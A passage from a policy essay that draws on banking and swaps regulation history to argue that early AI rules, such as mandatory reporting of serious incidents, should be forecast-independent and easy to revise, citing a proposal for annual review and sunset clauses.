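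The argument is strongest against detailed rules that are hard to undo. Once banks had built a business around the 20% weight on AAA securities, changing it took a crisis and an act of Congress. The argument is weaker against rules that do not depend on a forecast. Regulators could set a leverage ratio without a view about mortgages, and they could require companies to report serious incidents that happen before or after release without a view about which kind of AI failure will matter most.

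Officials can also make early rules easy to correct. Mehta proposes reviewing the reporting format at least once a year, allowing emergency changes and having the whole system expire unless lawmakers renew it, partly to prevent a government from using safety reports for surveillance or coercion. Congress did the opposite with swaps in 2000, when it replaced an exemption that the CFTC could revise with one that only a new law could undo.
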